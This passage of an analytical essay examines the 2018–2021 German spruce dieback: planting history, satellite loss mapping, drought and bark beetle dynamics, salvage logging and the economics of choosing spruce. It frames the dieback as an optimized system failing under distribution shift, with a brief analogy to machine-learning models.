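# The 2018–2021 German spruce dieback as failure of an optimized system under distribution shift

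## The forests that died and the claim made about them

Between 2018 and 2021, storms, drought and bark beetles killed large areas of Norway spruce (*Picea abies*) in Germany. This conifer is the country's most important timber tree, and most of it was planted in places where it would not grow naturally. Foresters call the death of trees over a large area within a few years "dieback". People also use the German dieback as an analogy for systems that are tuned to past conditions, perform well until conditions change, and have a good record that hides this weakness. The analogy is supposed to apply to artificial intelligence because developers also tune AI systems on past data.

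### Norway spruce in Germany

The native range of Norway spruce in Germany, where it grows without anyone planting it, is mainly cool, wet uplands and mountains: the Alps, and enclaves in lower ranges such as the Harz, the Black Forest and the Ore Mountains. *Acidophilous Picea forests of the montane to alpine levels (Vaccinio-Piceetea)*, a habitat description from the federal nature conservation agency (BfN), limits natural spruce forest to the same kind of terrain and excludes plantations elsewhere. According to *Der Wald in Deutschland*, the Thünen Institute's summary of the National Forest Inventory, beech forest would cover 74 percent of today's forest area without human influence and oak forest 16 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other forest types, including spruce.

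*Tree species–specific forest canopy cover loss in Germany (2018–2024)*, by Wegler, Thonfeld and colleagues, reports that spruce made up 25.4 percent of the forest area in the 2012 inventory and 20.9 percent in the 2022 inventory. Spruce was the most common tree in the country in 2012, but pine had overtaken it by 2022. The spruce area shrank by 461,000 hectares (4,610 square kilometres), or 16.8 percent, over the decade.

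Some of that decline was deliberate. According to Bundeswaldinventur's *quo vadis spruce*, the federal and state governments began paying for forest conversion after the great storms of the early 1990s, to replace unsuitable pure spruce stands with mixed or broadleaved ones. The area under spruce had already shrunk by 242,000 hectares between 2002 and 2012, before the dieback. The drop from one inventory to the next is therefore a poor measure of how much forest died.

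A stand is a patch of forest that foresters can manage as a unit. A secondary spruce stand is one on a site where other species, usually beech or oak, would dominate naturally. A monoculture is a stand made up almost entirely of one tree species. The two categories overlap a good deal in Germany, but a pure spruce forest high in the Alps can be natural, and a lowland stand of spruce and beech is secondary without being a monoculture. Wegler and colleagues note that most German spruce stands lie outside the species' natural range. Many are also uniform in age. The German Aerospace Center's *First consistent forest structure survey for Germany from 2017 to 2022* (2024) describes extensive plantations of same-age spruce and pine dating from the mid-twentieth century onwards.

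Many of the spruce forests officially counted as mixed could still be close to monocultures. The inventory classed 75 percent of spruce forest as mixed in 2022, up from 72 percent in 2012, but a forest qualifies if it contains trees of at least two botanical genera and each genus takes up at least 10 percent of the area. A stand of 90 percent spruce and 10 percent birch therefore counts as mixed, even if the birch grows only in a lower layer under a pure spruce canopy. Wegler and colleagues report, citing several earlier studies, that the damage of recent years fell mainly on homogeneous conifer stands.

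The rotation is the time between establishing a stand and harvesting it. Wegler and colleagues give 80 to 120 years as typical for pine. Spruce rotations are on a similar scale. The average German spruce was 73 years old in 2022, and the conifers planted in the 1950s and 1960s are only now reaching harvest age. A forester therefore has to choose a species that can withstand the weather for most of a century. Many of the trees that died did so before the end of their rotation. The inventory shows marked losses of conifer area in the age classes from 21 to 60 years, which the Thünen Institute attributes chiefly to the beetle outbreak.

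### From the storms of 2017–18 to the losses after 2021

The trouble began in late summer 2017, when a severe storm flattened forests around Passau in Bavaria. In January 2018, the storm Friederike brought down about 11 million cubic metres of timber, mostly in the north and east. The spruce bark beetle breeds well in fresh windthrow, the trees that a storm has uprooted or broken.

2018, 2019 and 2020 were record years for dryness and heat, according to a release on the national forest condition survey carried by the science news service idw. Drought weakened the spruces' defences and the beetles multiplied. *A First Assessment of Canopy Cover Loss in Germany's Forests* (Thonfeld, Gessner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the area of lost forest was still fairly small in 2018 because the trees needed time to die. Most of what looked like new clearings early that year was probably ground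 where crews had cleared windthrown trees.

Losses across all species rose from 106,461 hectares in 2018 to 176,912 hectares in 2020, according to Thonfeld, Kacic and colleagues in *Forest canopy cover loss dynamics in Germany between 2017 and 2024*. Spruce drove the rise. Wegler and colleagues found that spruce-dominated forest lost almost 1,200 square kilometres in 2020, about 4 percent of its area, and accounted for more than 60 percent of all losses in both 2020 and 2021. Timber statistics also show a peak in 2020, when German forests yielded 60.1 million cubic metres of damaged wood, the most since the series began in 1990 and nearly three quarters of all wood felled that year.

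Much of this wood came out of the forest through salvage logging, the felling and removal of dead, damaged or infested trees. It is meant to save the timber's value and to remove beetles before they reach the next stand. During the drought years, crews cleared outbreak areas and their surroundings on a huge scale, although researchers increasingly doubt how well the method works. The slopes of the Harz are therefore bare because of both beetles and logging. In some national parks, where forestry is limited, the dead spruces often stayed standing. Some timber was left behind elsewhere too. Across the country, 14 percent of the volume of damaged wood from the ten years before the 2022 inventory was still in the forest.

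The usual dates for the dieback, 2018 to 2021, cover its worst phase, but it continued after that. The weather in 2021 was roughly normal, but 2022 was again too dry and too warm, and three winter storms struck in quick succession that February. BMEL, the federal agriculture ministry, reported that the death rate of spruce rose in 2022. By 2023 the annual loss for all species had fallen to 87,415 hectares, about half the 2020 figure. The forest was still disappearing fast in 2024 in the uplands along the border of Thuringia and Bavaria.

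### What the satellites measured

Nearly all the national loss figures come from one group at the German Aerospace Center, and they measure canopy cover loss rather than tree death. Canopy cover loss is the forest area whose tree crowns have disappeared in satellite images, whether through death, storm or felling. The group's map uses images from the European Sentinel-2 and American Landsat satellites and divides Germany into square pixels 10 metres on a side.

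The method starts from the fact that a closed forest is dark, green and moist when seen from above, while a clearing or a stand of dead trees is brighter, less green and drier. For each pixel the researchers compute brightness (B), greenness (G) and wetness (W) from the reflected light. They then express each as a distance from the forest average in standard deviations. For brightness:

B_r = (B − B_μ) / B_σ

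Here B_μ is the mean brightness of forest pixels and B_σ their standard deviation. They treat greenness and wetness in the same way and combine the three into a disturbance index:

DI = B_r − (G_r + W_r)

A pixel that is one standard deviation brighter, one less green and one drier than average forest has an index of 1 − (−1 − 1) = 3. Healthy forest usually scores slightly below zero.

The researchers next compare every month with the same pixel's median for 2017, the last year before the drought. If the index has risen by more than 2, the pixel counts as abnormal for that month. A single abnormal month could be a missed cloud, so they don't count it as loss on its own. The 2022 assessment dated loss from the first two consecutive abnormal months, provided that the pixel was also abnormal at the end of the observation period. The later version requires six consecutive abnormal months and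 still counts a pixel as lost if it turns green again. In one spruce pixel in southern Thuringia, for example, beetles infested the trees in 2018, and crews cleared the site in April 2019.

When Thonfeld and colleagues tested the newer map against an independent set of reference points, it was right for 92 percent of them. About 92 percent of the points it marked as disturbed really were, but it detected only about 80 percent of the disturbed points, so it marked too few overall. Fires have known dates and so provide a check on the timing. A forest fire near Treuenbrietzen in Brandenburg on 23 August 2018 appeared in the earlier map as a loss in September. Beetle outbreaks are harder to date because a spruce fades over months and its crown may not disappear from the image until someone fells the tree. Two thirds of all recorded losses fell between November and April, the season of storms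 and logging.

The totals cover different periods and should not be mixed.

| Period | Forest covered | Canopy cover loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to April 2021 | All species | 501,361 ha (4.9% of forest area) | Thonfeld and colleagues, 2022 |
| September 2017 to September 2024 | All species | 924,071 ha (8.4% of forest area) | Thonfeld and colleagues, 2026 |
| 2018 to 2024 | All species | 8,764 km², or 876,400 ha (7.6% of forest area) | Wegler and colleagues, 2026 |
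| 2018 to 2024 | Spruce-dominated | 4,497 km², or 449,700 ha (18.6% of 2016 spruce area) | Wegler and colleagues, 2026 |

The figure of 501,361 hectares is less certain than its precision suggests. About 122,000 of those hectares were detected in the final winter, when snow and cloud hid much of the country, and no later summer images existed to confirm the finding. But when the team estimated the area from hand-checked sample points instead of counting pixels, they got 643,735 hectares, plus or minus 120,726. Official statistics for about the same period put the area at only roughly 295,000 hectares, but they cover land that needs replanting, and many damaged stands had enough young trees underneath to recover without it.

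To calculate spruce losses, Wegler and colleagues had to identify which species had been growing in each pixel before the trees were lost. They classified the species from satellite images for every year from 2016 to 2024, using only images from before the loss where one had occurred. They then assigned each pixel its most frequent classification to make a species map for 2016. They left pixels where spruce tied with another species out of the main count of 4,497 square kilometres. Including those pixels could add at most 332 square kilometres.

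The measure could overstate or understate the dieback. It includes ordinary harvests, fires, new open-pit mines and stands that owners removed as part of forest conversion, because clearings look much the same from orbit whatever their cause. It also misses scattered dead trees, since a single dead crown rarely fills a 10-metre pixel.

Routine harvest can explain only part of the spruce loss. With rotations of 80 to 120 years, seven years of felling would clear between 6 and 9 percent of a forest. Wegler and colleagues make this comparison for pine, which lost 7.4 percent, and conclude that its losses slightly exceeded normal harvesting. Spruce lost 18.6 percent, two to three times the routine amount. The comparison for spruce is rough because the rotation range comes from pine, but it probably understates the excess. From the winter of 2017–18 on, German foresters harvested almost nothing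 but damaged timber, so much of the routine felling assumed in the calculation never took place.

### The claim

It is easy to tell these events as a story about optimization. An optimized system, in the sense that matters here, is one whose design somebody chose to score highly on a stated objective under assumed conditions. A distribution shift is a change in the conditions a system meets, relative to those for which it was chosen or trained. With those two terms the story becomes an argument with five premises:

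1. Foresters chose the spruce forests for a narrow objective.
2. The choice suited the conditions of the past.
3. Conditions then changed.
4. The losses came from the choice and the change together.
5. The forests' past performance had hidden the weakness.

If all five premises are true, the dieback is a case of hidden fragility, a weakness that does not show in performance under past conditions. But the premises are of different kinds, and evidence for one may not support another.

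Premise 1 is about motives, and it would be false if the people who planted spruce had mostly been planting whatever would grow on their land. Premise 2 is about how well spruce had done in the past, and it would be false if lowland spruce had been doing badly all along. Premise 3 could mean either that the weather was extreme for a few years or that the climate had changed. These are different claims, because a rare, extreme drought can occur even in a stable climate.

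Premise 4 is a causal claim. It implies that the same spruce stands would have survived if the old conditions had continued, and that a different forest on the same ground would have survived the new ones. Neither follows from the loss figures alone. We would expect an 18.6 percent loss if planting and climate had acted together, but a drought severe enough to kill spruce wherever it grew might have caused the same loss.

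Premise 5, that the weakness was hidden, is a claim about what people knew. Decades of good growth might well have misled foresters if they had judged their stands only by growth. But if some of them had seen the danger and said so, the weakness was not hidden, and the interesting question is why good growth counted for more than their warnings.

The argument then extends to AI by analogy. A machine-learning model is an optimized system in a fairly literal sense, because developers adjust it until it scores highly on a set of examples and then usually test it on more examples of the same sort. If the analogy holds, a model with excellent test scores may have a weakness like that of the lowland spruce, which would show only under conditions unlike those of its training. If many people depend on the same model, it could fail them all at once.

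This step needs its own premise, that forests and models are alike in whatever caused the losses. All five premises about spruce could be true and the inference could still fail, for instance if the decisive factor was an insect that spreads from tree to tree and has no counterpart in software. AI systems may also be fragile in just the way the analogy suggests even if the popular account of the forests is wrong. Researchers can test on the model itself whether it holds up under new conditions.

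## How drought, storms and bark beetles killed the spruce

Drought weakened the German spruces and storms gave bark beetles a place to breed, but the beetles killed most of the trees that died. Premise 4 of the argument, that the planting and the new conditions together caused the losses, is about this chain of events.

### What drought does to a spruce

Spruce roots mostly stay near the surface. According to the federal environment agency's *Endangered spruce stands and spruce bark beetle* (Umweltbundesamt, 2023), this makes the species vulnerable to storms as well as drought. Shallow roots anchor a tree poorly in strong winds and draw water from the layer of soil that dries out first.

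A spruce loses water through its stomata, tiny pores in the needles that also let in the carbon dioxide it needs for photosynthesis. Evaporation from the needles pulls water up the trunk in thin threads. As the soil dries, the tension on these threads grows until air bubbles break them and the wood stops conducting water. Dry air adds to the tension because it draws more water out of the needles. Ecologists measure the dryness of the air as vapour pressure deficit (VPD), which is how far the air is from being saturated with water.

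Spruce closes its stomata early in a drought. *The increasing role of drought as an inciting factor* (Das, Baldo and colleagues, 2025) explains that this protects the tree from a breakdown of its water supply but limits photosynthesis, and with it the production of compounds that keep beetles out. *The Kroof experiment* (2021) describes a drought experiment in Kranzberg Forest, Bavaria, on 12 plots of mature European beech and Norway spruce, with retractable roofs to keep off the rain and metre-deep trenches to cut the roots off from water outside. The spruces reduced their water use by up to 80 percent by closing their stomata. Over the years, their total needle area also shrank, which eased the water shortage for the remaining needles.

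The Kranzberg trees went through severe drought from 2014 to mid-2019. Grams (2026) reports in *Come back stronger?* that they then had five years to recover before a renewed drought, so at least some mature spruces can survive several very dry summers. Many German spruces died much faster. Forest owners near Schwenda in eastern Germany told a reporter for Science's *Forest Fight* (2021) that they saw tall trees go from apparently healthy to dead in three weeks. Lack of water alone is unlikely to explain such rapid deaths.

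A spruce defends itself against insects mainly with resin. Ducts in the bark hold this sticky mixture of terpenes, which poisons beetles and traps them as it hardens. The bark also contains phenolics, which work largely against fungi. The tree makes both terpenes and phenolics from sugar. Drought closes the stomata, which reduces sugar production and may leave the tree with too little resin to keep beetles out.

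Netherer, Kandasamy and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Interactions among Norway spruce, the bark beetle Ips typographus* and found that resin flow can increase under mild to moderate drought but falls or stops when drought is severe. One proposed explanation for the increase is that a tree short of water stops growing before it stops photosynthesizing, which leaves more sugar for defence.

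### Testing thirsty trees with beetles

Netherer, Matthews and colleagues ran the first direct test on mature spruces, using 18 trees in a 90-year-old stand in the Rosalia Mountains in Lower Austria (*Do water-limiting conditions predispose Norway spruce to bark beetle attack?*, 2014). Six trees stood under a full roof, six under a roof that covered half the ground, and six had no roof. The roofs were only 1.2 metres high, well below the crowns, so they kept rain off the soil but did not change the air around the needles. In that respect the experiment was milder than a real drought, which usually brings hot, dry air as well.

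The team fixed a wooden box to each trunk, open towards the bark, and let 20 laboratory-reared beetles into it for about a day. The beetles could bore into the tree, stay in the box or leave through an exit. The researchers counted an attack as defended if resin flowed from the hole, and as successful if they found dry boring dust and no resin. They repeated this 11 times between May and September 2013.

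In a later experiment nearby, reported in *Drought increases Norway spruce susceptibility to the Eurasian spruce bark beetle*, Netherer, Lehmanski and colleagues (2024) gave ten trees a roof each and compared them with ten uncovered trees, using the same kind of box. The drought was longer than in the earlier experiment but much milder. Researchers measure a tree's drought stress by the tension of the water in its twigs before dawn, expressed as a negative pressure. The lowest value was −1.13 megapascals, compared with −4.15 in the earlier experiment. Spruce wood loses half its capacity to conduct water at about −3.3 to −3.5 megapascals.

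| Drought and year of test | Trees | Attacks | Of these, successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, 2013 | 6 uncovered | 36 | 13 (36%) |
| Severe, 2013 | 6 fully roofed | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Mild, first year (2019) | 10 uncovered | 38 | 7 (18%) |
| Mild, first year (2019) | 10 roofed | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Mild, second year (2020) | 10 uncovered | 47 | 10 (21%) |
| Mild, second year (2020) | 10 roofed | 60 | 18 (30%) |

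Severe drought made it easier for beetles to enter a tree, but it didn't attract more of them. The difference in the number of attacks in 2013 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in their success rate is stronger, but it comes from 92 attacks in total, including those on the half-covered trees, and is only just statistically significant. The driest trees attracted the fewest beetles. A tree's condition on the day of an attack mattered more than whether it had a roof. During a natural dry spell in July 2013, the uncovered trees were the worst at fending off attacks.

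Mild drought did not raise attacks in its first year, when the roofed trees received about a third of them. In the second year their share rose to 56 percent, even though their resin flow and terpene content were no lower than those of the uncovered trees. Their growth rings had narrowed, but their sugar and starch had not declined. Contrary to the simple explanation, then, less photosynthesis did not lead to less resin under mild drought. Resin still mattered, because the roofed trees with the strongest flow had the fewest attacks.

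The later team also infected the trees with two fungi that the beetles carry. After six weeks, one fungus had left wounds about 38 percent larger in the roofed trees, while the other showed no clear difference. A beetle may therefore do more harm in a drought-stressed tree than in a well-watered one.

Both experiments used only a few beetles per tree, so they measured how an attack begins. The effects were modest. If drought had changed each beetle's odds by only this much, and the number of beetles had stayed the same, Germany probably would not have lost 4 percent of its spruce-dominated forest in a single year.

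### How beetles overwhelm a healthy tree

The European spruce bark beetle, *Ips typographus*, breeds in the inner bark, the layer that carries sugar from the needles down to the roots. *Living with bark beetles* (Hlásny, Krokene and colleagues, 2019) describes its life cycle. Adults bore through the bark, cut a small chamber and attract mates. The females then dig long galleries and lay eggs along the sides, and the larvae eat their way outwards. After pupating, the new adults leave to find another tree or a place to spend the winter. If a tree is crowded, some mothers leave and lay a second batch of eggs elsewhere, known as a sister brood. A tree feeds only one generation, because the larvae use up the inner bark.

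A healthy spruce can usually stop a single beetle with a flow of resin. The species overcomes this defense with aggregation pheromones, chemical signals that draw hundreds of beetles to the same trunk within a short time. The beetles make part of the signal from alpha-pinene, a main component of the same resin. The fungi they carry help them by breaking down the tree's toxins, and one of these fungi can also produce a component of the pheromone.

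Each new hole uses up some of the tree's resin. The tree can seal only so many holes before its defences run out, and later beetles then meet little resistance. Hlásny and colleagues estimate that it takes hundreds of attacks to overcome a healthy tree, but they give no fixed threshold. One is unlikely to exist, since a vigorous tree can resist more beetles than a weakened one. Once its defences are overcome, the tree almost always dies, because the beetles' galleries cut off the flow of sugar to the roots and the fungi eventually block the wood that carries water up.

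Eighty years of resisting beetles was little evidence that a spruce would survive an outbreak, because it had resisted only a few at a time. Its chances in an outbreak depended on how many beetles were breeding in the trees around it, which a forester could not judge from the spruce's own growth and health.

### From fallen trees to living ones

Most of the time there are too few beetles for a mass attack. They breed in storm-felled or dying trees, which have little or no defence left. Such trees are scarce, which keeps beetle numbers low.

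Within a day, a big storm leaves bark beetles a large supply of inner bark with hardly any resistance, which remains usable for one or two seasons. At first the fallen trunks protect the surrounding forest by drawing beetles out of it. But the beetles' offspring soon exhaust the fallen wood, and a much larger population then leaves in search of bark. If there are enough beetles to overcome the defenses of healthy trees, the outbreak begins to sustain itself. Healthy trees are harder to enter than dying ones but feed more larvae, so each successful attack produces more beetles.

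Marini, Økland and colleagues (2016), in *Climate drivers of bark beetle outbreak dynamics in Norway spruce forests*, looked for this sequence in 17 records of beetle damage from eight European countries, covering roughly three decades up to 2011. They measured the growth of the damage from one year to the next as

R = ln(L_t / L_{t−1})

where L_t is the volume of standing timber that beetles killed in year t. R is positive when the damage grows and negative when it shrinks. It tended to be higher when storms had felled a lot of timber the year before, which fits the idea that beetles breed in fallen trees in the first summer and kill standing ones in the second.

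Damage also grew faster in warm summers and after dry years. Marini and colleagues found no sign that storms, heat and drought reinforced one another, although they had expected it. After a large storm, heat and drought made less difference than usual. Their explanation is that enough beetles had already bred in the fallen trees to overwhelm healthy spruces, even without a drought.

Storms and drought hit Germany almost together. The storms of late summer 2017 and January 2018 left fresh wood for the beetles that swarmed in spring 2018. By Marini and colleagues' timetable, the main attack on standing trees should have followed in 2019, though it could have come sooner because beetle populations grow faster in fallen wood where two or more generations hatch in a summer. Spruce losses climbed from 2018 to a peak in 2020, which fits storms and drought equally well as causes. Das and colleagues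 point out that drought can start an outbreak without any windthrow, so we cannot tell from the national timing how much each contributed.

### How warmth adds generations

Insects develop faster when it is warm. Entomologists keep track of this in degree-days: for each day they take the number of degrees by which the average temperature exceeds the minimum for development, and they add these numbers up. In PHENIPS, a widely used model of the spruce bark beetle that Baier and colleagues published in 2007, one generation needs about 557 degree-days above 8.3 °C. At a steady temperature T, the number of days it takes is

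D = 557 / (T − 8.3)

At 18.3 °C that is 557 / 10, or about 56 days. At 20.3 °C it is 557 / 12, or about 46 days.

A ten-day difference in development time can decide whether another generation fits into the summer. Over a season of 140 days, a steady 18.3 °C supplies 1,400 degree-days, enough for two generations and half of a third. A steady 20.3 °C supplies 1,680, just over the 1,671 that three generations need. Most of the half-finished third brood in the cooler summer dies, because beetles usually have to reach adulthood before winter to survive it. In real summers, temperatures fluctuate, sunlit bark is warmer than shaded bark, and the beetles seem to become less active as the days shorten, even in warm weather.

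If each killed tree supplies enough beetles to kill four more, one infested tree leads to 4 dead trees in the first generation, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. A summer with time for a third generation therefore has four times as many dead trees in its last wave as a summer with two. Four is the low end of the range in the forest simulation that Das and colleagues used, where each infested tree sends out 4 to 24 groups of beetles, each just large enough to colonize another tree. With 24, the third wave would be 13,824 trees. These figures leave out beetles that die before they reach a new host.

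According to the Umweltbundesamt, bark beetles normally produce two generations in a summer, and each female lays up to 80 eggs. It says that in years such as 2018, a single female can have a six-figure number of offspring. Three generations would produce that many if every egg survived and half were female. The first 80 eggs would yield 40 daughters, which would lay 3,200 eggs, and the 1,600 females among those would lay 128,000. Hlásny and colleagues put growth under optimal conditions at a little over 15-fold per generation, well below the 40-fold that 80 eggs per pair would imply. Even at 15-fold, the population would grow 225-fold in two generations and 3,375-fold in three.

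### What ends an outbreak

Growth like this cannot last long. Beetles prefer trees that are more than about 60 years old or 20 to 25 centimetres thick, because younger ones have too little bark to feed a large brood. Once the suitable trees in an area are dead, the beetles must leave or starve. Crowding limits their numbers even before then. When many females lay in the same trunk, each raises fewer young, and those that move on to vigorous trees are more likely to drown in resin. Marini and colleagues found evidence of these limits in their records. The more timber beetles had killed in one year, the more slowly the damage grew in the next, or the faster it shrank.

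Woodpeckers, predatory beetles, parasitic wasps and disease kill part of every generation of bark beetles. Cold or wet weather can also slow their breeding, and rain helps the surviving trees recover their defences. Beetle damage in Germany rose quickly after the hot, dry summer of 2003 and stayed high for some years, but a rainy May and a cold September in 2007 then held back breeding, according to Umweltbundesamt. It is unclear how much each of these factors contributes, and Hlásny and colleagues write that researchers know relatively little about how outbreaks collapse.

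From 2018 to 2020, most of these checks on the beetles were weak. Three consecutive years of record heat and dryness kept weakening more trees, and Germany had a lot of spruce at a susceptible age. Losses fell after the wetter year of 2021, but by then the beetles had also used up many of the most suitable stands, so the weather may not fully explain the drop.

### Why salvage logging fell behind

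Foresters try to end an outbreak earlier by salvage logging, but they have to remove each infested tree while the brood is still under the bark. If each infested tree supplies beetles for four more and crews remove a share s of the infested trees in time, the number of infested trees changes by a factor of 4(1 − s) each generation, so the outbreak shrinks only if s is more than 75 percent. If each tree supplies beetles for 24 more, s has to be more than about 96 percent. Natural deaths among the beetles make the task easier, but crews would still have to find a large majority of infested trees in every generation.

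Crews also have to find infested trees quickly. Needles stay green in the first phase of an attack, and often the only sign is a little boring dust on the bark. Trees attacked in late summer may not change colour until the following spring. By the time a crown is visibly red, the new generation of beetles may have left. By the degree-day calculation, a generation takes about 56 days to develop at 18.3 °C and 46 at 20.3 °C, so the warmth that allowed an extra generation also left crews less time to deal with each one. They have even less time if the parent beetles leave early to start a sister brood.

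Beetle brood survives in a felled log left beside a forest road, so someone has to haul the log away, strip its bark or treat it. Stripping the bark reduced the number of emerging beetles by 96 percent in one trial, but it takes a lot of labour. Traps with artificial pheromones are no substitute because they usually catch only 3 to 10 percent of a beetle population, and most of Germany has stopped using them for control.

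Germany had 60.1 million cubic metres of damaged wood in 2020 alone, far more than forestry normally handles. The Umweltbundesamt reports that the volume of beetle-damaged timber after the drought years reached 189 times the average for 1998 to 2017. That figure is probably for the worst-hit of the eight federal states that supplied data, because the agency plots each state separately and describes the rise across all eight only as several-fold. Either way, a workforce and truck fleet sized for an average year could not keep up.

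The sawmills could not cut the wood fast enough either. Forest owners can store logs for longer by keeping them wet, but Central Europe had too little space for that. Meanwhile the logs lost value, because the fungi stain the wood blue within two to nine months of a beetle attack. The stain does not weaken the wood but makes it harder to sell.

Timber prices then collapsed as owners rushed to sell damaged timber before it lost more value. Some also sold healthy timber because they expected prices to keep falling, which pushed prices down further. In the neighbouring Czech Republic, according to Hlásny and colleagues, a cubic metre of timber cost 56 to 64 euros between 2011 and 2017 and 14 to 16 euros during the outbreak of 2018. Prices in Sweden fell less after the storm Gudrun in 2005, from 40 to 25 euros, and recovered over the next few years.

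At prices as low as the Czech ones, salvage logging can cost more than the wood brings in. The von Beymes, the owners near Schwenda, had bought nearly 500 hectares of forest in 2002 and planned to live off its spruce. When the trees died, they cut and sold what they could, but the logs were worth less than the cost of cutting and stacking them.

Low timber prices weaken the incentive to fell infested trees just when speed matters most for the neighbouring stands. The owner pays for the felling, but much of the benefit goes to whoever owns the trees nearby. Once the beetles have left a tree, felling it does not stop them, and Hlásny and colleagues suggest that leaving such trees standing can free crews for more useful work. In the worst years, though, crews often had to choose between dead timber that was losing value every month and green trees that still had beetles under the bark.

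## Why spruce was planted and which risks were known

The beetles had so many spruces of a susceptible age to attack in 2018 because people had planted them decades earlier. Premise 1 of the argument is that foresters chose these forests for a narrow objective, and premise 5 is that the forests' good record then hid their weakness. Both premises depend on what foresters wanted and knew long before the drought.

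### What makes a planted forest an optimized system

To decide whether a planted forest was an optimized system, we have to identify its objective, the options, the constraints and the assumed conditions. The objective is whatever the planter wanted more of, such as timber or money. The options are the species and planting methods to choose from, and constraints such as a lack of seedlings rule some of them out. The assumed conditions are the climate, pests and prices that the planter expected over the life of the stand. In symbols, the planter picks

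x* = the plan x in F with the highest J(x, θ₀)

where F is the set of plans that the constraints leave open, J is the objective and θ₀ stands for the assumed conditions. Foresters need not have written any of this down. A practical test is whether they would have planted different trees if they had wanted something else.

Planting spruce out of habit does not meet this test, because a farmer who plants it just because his father did compares no options and would plant the same trees whatever he wanted from them. The case is less clear if he copies a neighbour whose spruce sells well. He may be copying the result of someone else's careful choice, but he also adopts that person's assumptions about the climate without knowing what they were.

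If spruce is the only tree that will grow on a cold clearing full of deer, the feasible set F contains only one plan, and that plan is best under every objective. We then can't infer from the choice of spruce what the planter was trying to achieve.

### Why foresters chose spruce

By the eighteenth century, livestock and heavy felling had ruined much of Germany's forest, and foresters started spruce plantations to restore it. *Norway Spruce Conversion* (Spiecker, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) traces the planting of conifers across Europe to the fear of a timber shortage. Foresters wanted a tree that would grow on degraded open ground and yield wood soon. They planted spruce and pine so far beyond their natural ranges that the forest went from two thirds broadleaved trees to two thirds conifers, according to *Forstliche Generhaltung und Naturschutz*, from the north German conservation academy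 NNA.

Spruce was attractive because young plantations established reliably and grew fast, and the wood had many uses, according to Franz Brosinger and Simon Östreicher in *Fichtenwälder im Klimawandel* (2009), a volume on spruce and climate change from Bavaria's forestry institute, LWF. Ehrminger, Zeppenfeld and colleagues (2026) add in *Quantifying the probability of bark beetle induced damage* that spruce withstands frost and browsing. Both traits matter most on bare land, where there is no canopy to keep in warmth at night and late frosts can kill young beeches, which normally grow up in the shade of old trees. Deer also prefer beech, oak and fir seedlings to spruce.

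Spruce grew fast and produced good timber, which made it attractive to anyone who wanted wood or income. Frost and deer ruled out beech and fir. Brosinger and Östreicher count rising deer numbers among the main reasons spruce displaced beech, oak and fir. Those numbers were partly a human choice, because landowners and hunters together could have reduced them, but a forester with no say over hunting had to plant trees that could survive the deer.

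In the nineteenth century, foresters also began to choose trees by explicit calculation. The doctrine of soil rent (*Bodenreinertragslehre*) treats a forest as an investment. The best species and rotation are the ones that make the bare land worth the most. Suppose that planting costs C, that the harvest after T years brings in R, that the interest rate is i, and that the cycle repeats forever. Leaving out thinnings and running costs, the land is worth

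B = (R − C(1 + i)^T) / ((1 + i)^T − 1)

At 3 percent interest and before planting costs, a harvest worth 10,000 euros gives a land value of 1,037 euros if it comes after 80 years, but 162 euros if it comes after 140. An oak stand harvested at 140 years would therefore have to sell for more than six times as much as a spruce stand harvested at 80 to give the same land value. Each extra euro spent on seedlings or fences has to bring in another 10.64 euros at harvest 80 years later, so low planting costs also matter a great deal.

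A forester who planted by this formula fully met the definition of optimizing. The objective was B, the options were species and rotations, and one of the assumptions was that the trees would survive until harvest. Brosinger and Östreicher write that the doctrine did much to spread spruce. By 1900, spruce covered about the same share of Bavaria's forest as it did a century later, roughly 45 percent.

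Many owners of small woods probably never did such a calculation and copied the state foresters or their own parents. Their forests were less a product of optimization than the state's, though the two look alike from above.

### When people planted the stands that died

Many of the dying spruce stands do date from replanting after the Second World War, as the popular account holds, but Bavaria had about as much spruce in 1900 as in 2000. In *Why Germany's dying forests could be good news*, Dörrer (2024) reports that the Allies demanded timber as reparations, that by some estimates Germany lost as much as 10 percent of its forests as a result, and that foresters then replanted with spruce.

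Spruce planting goes back further in the Harz. People there felled the original broadleaved forests for charcoal to smelt ore and then planted spruce, according to *Gesunder Boden gesunder Wald*, a soil leaflet from LBEG, Lower Saxony's geological survey. According to *Clausthal-Zellerfeld*, a dossier from the conservation group Bergwaldprojekt, beetles and a violent winter storm destroyed most of that spruce around 1800, and foresters planted spruce again. Some of the stands felled after 1945 were already plantations on former beech land.

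Tree ages give a rough date for the stands that died in the recent dieback. German spruces were 73 years old on average in 2022, which dates the average tree to about 1949. A tree that was just over 60 when beetles killed it in 2020 dated from the late 1950s. The conifers lost from the age classes of 21 to 60 years started growing between about 1962 and 2001. The dead stands therefore include many from the post-war years, but also older ones and a good number from decades when Germany was rich and at peace.

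### Were the post-war forests optimized?

The replanting after 1945 is the hardest case for premise 1 because foresters had so little freedom. Stengele's *Die Forstwirtschaft in der ersten Nachkriegszeit 1945-1954* describes those years in South Baden, in the French occupation zone. Over three years, forced fellings there took 12.3 cubic metres of timber per hectare of forest, compared with 4.4 in the British zone and 1.3 in the American. Coal was short, so people also cut wood to heat their homes. West Germany had 351,000 hectares of cleared forest land in 1949 and still had 287,000 a year later.

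Foresters usually replanted the clearings with pure spruce, at up to 10,000 trees per hectare. Many of these were wildlings, self-sown seedlings dug up in the forest. The trade-press article *Germany particularly at risk* (Ebner, 2020) also attributes some of the later problems to overly dense planting and to planting stock unsuited to the site. *Die Wälder des Harzes* (Schmidt, Lorenz and Mölder, 2022) reports the same preference for spruce on clearings left by wartime and reparation fellings in the Harz.

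Foresters were arguably just planting what would survive. If the aim was to get trees back on the land quickly, spruce may have been the only workable choice. Some foresters tried to mix in other species on the large clearings, but Stengele writes that every attempt failed. Tar-based repellents meant to protect fir from deer burned its shoots, the fenced areas were too big to keep deer out, and the faster-growing spruce smothered the remaining firs.

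But Stengele also mentions that where beech had seeded itself, the young trees mostly survived only because foresters had run out of seedlings to plant. With enough spruce, the foresters would apparently have planted over the beech. A shortage of labour or money can't explain that preference, because letting the beech grow cost almost nothing.

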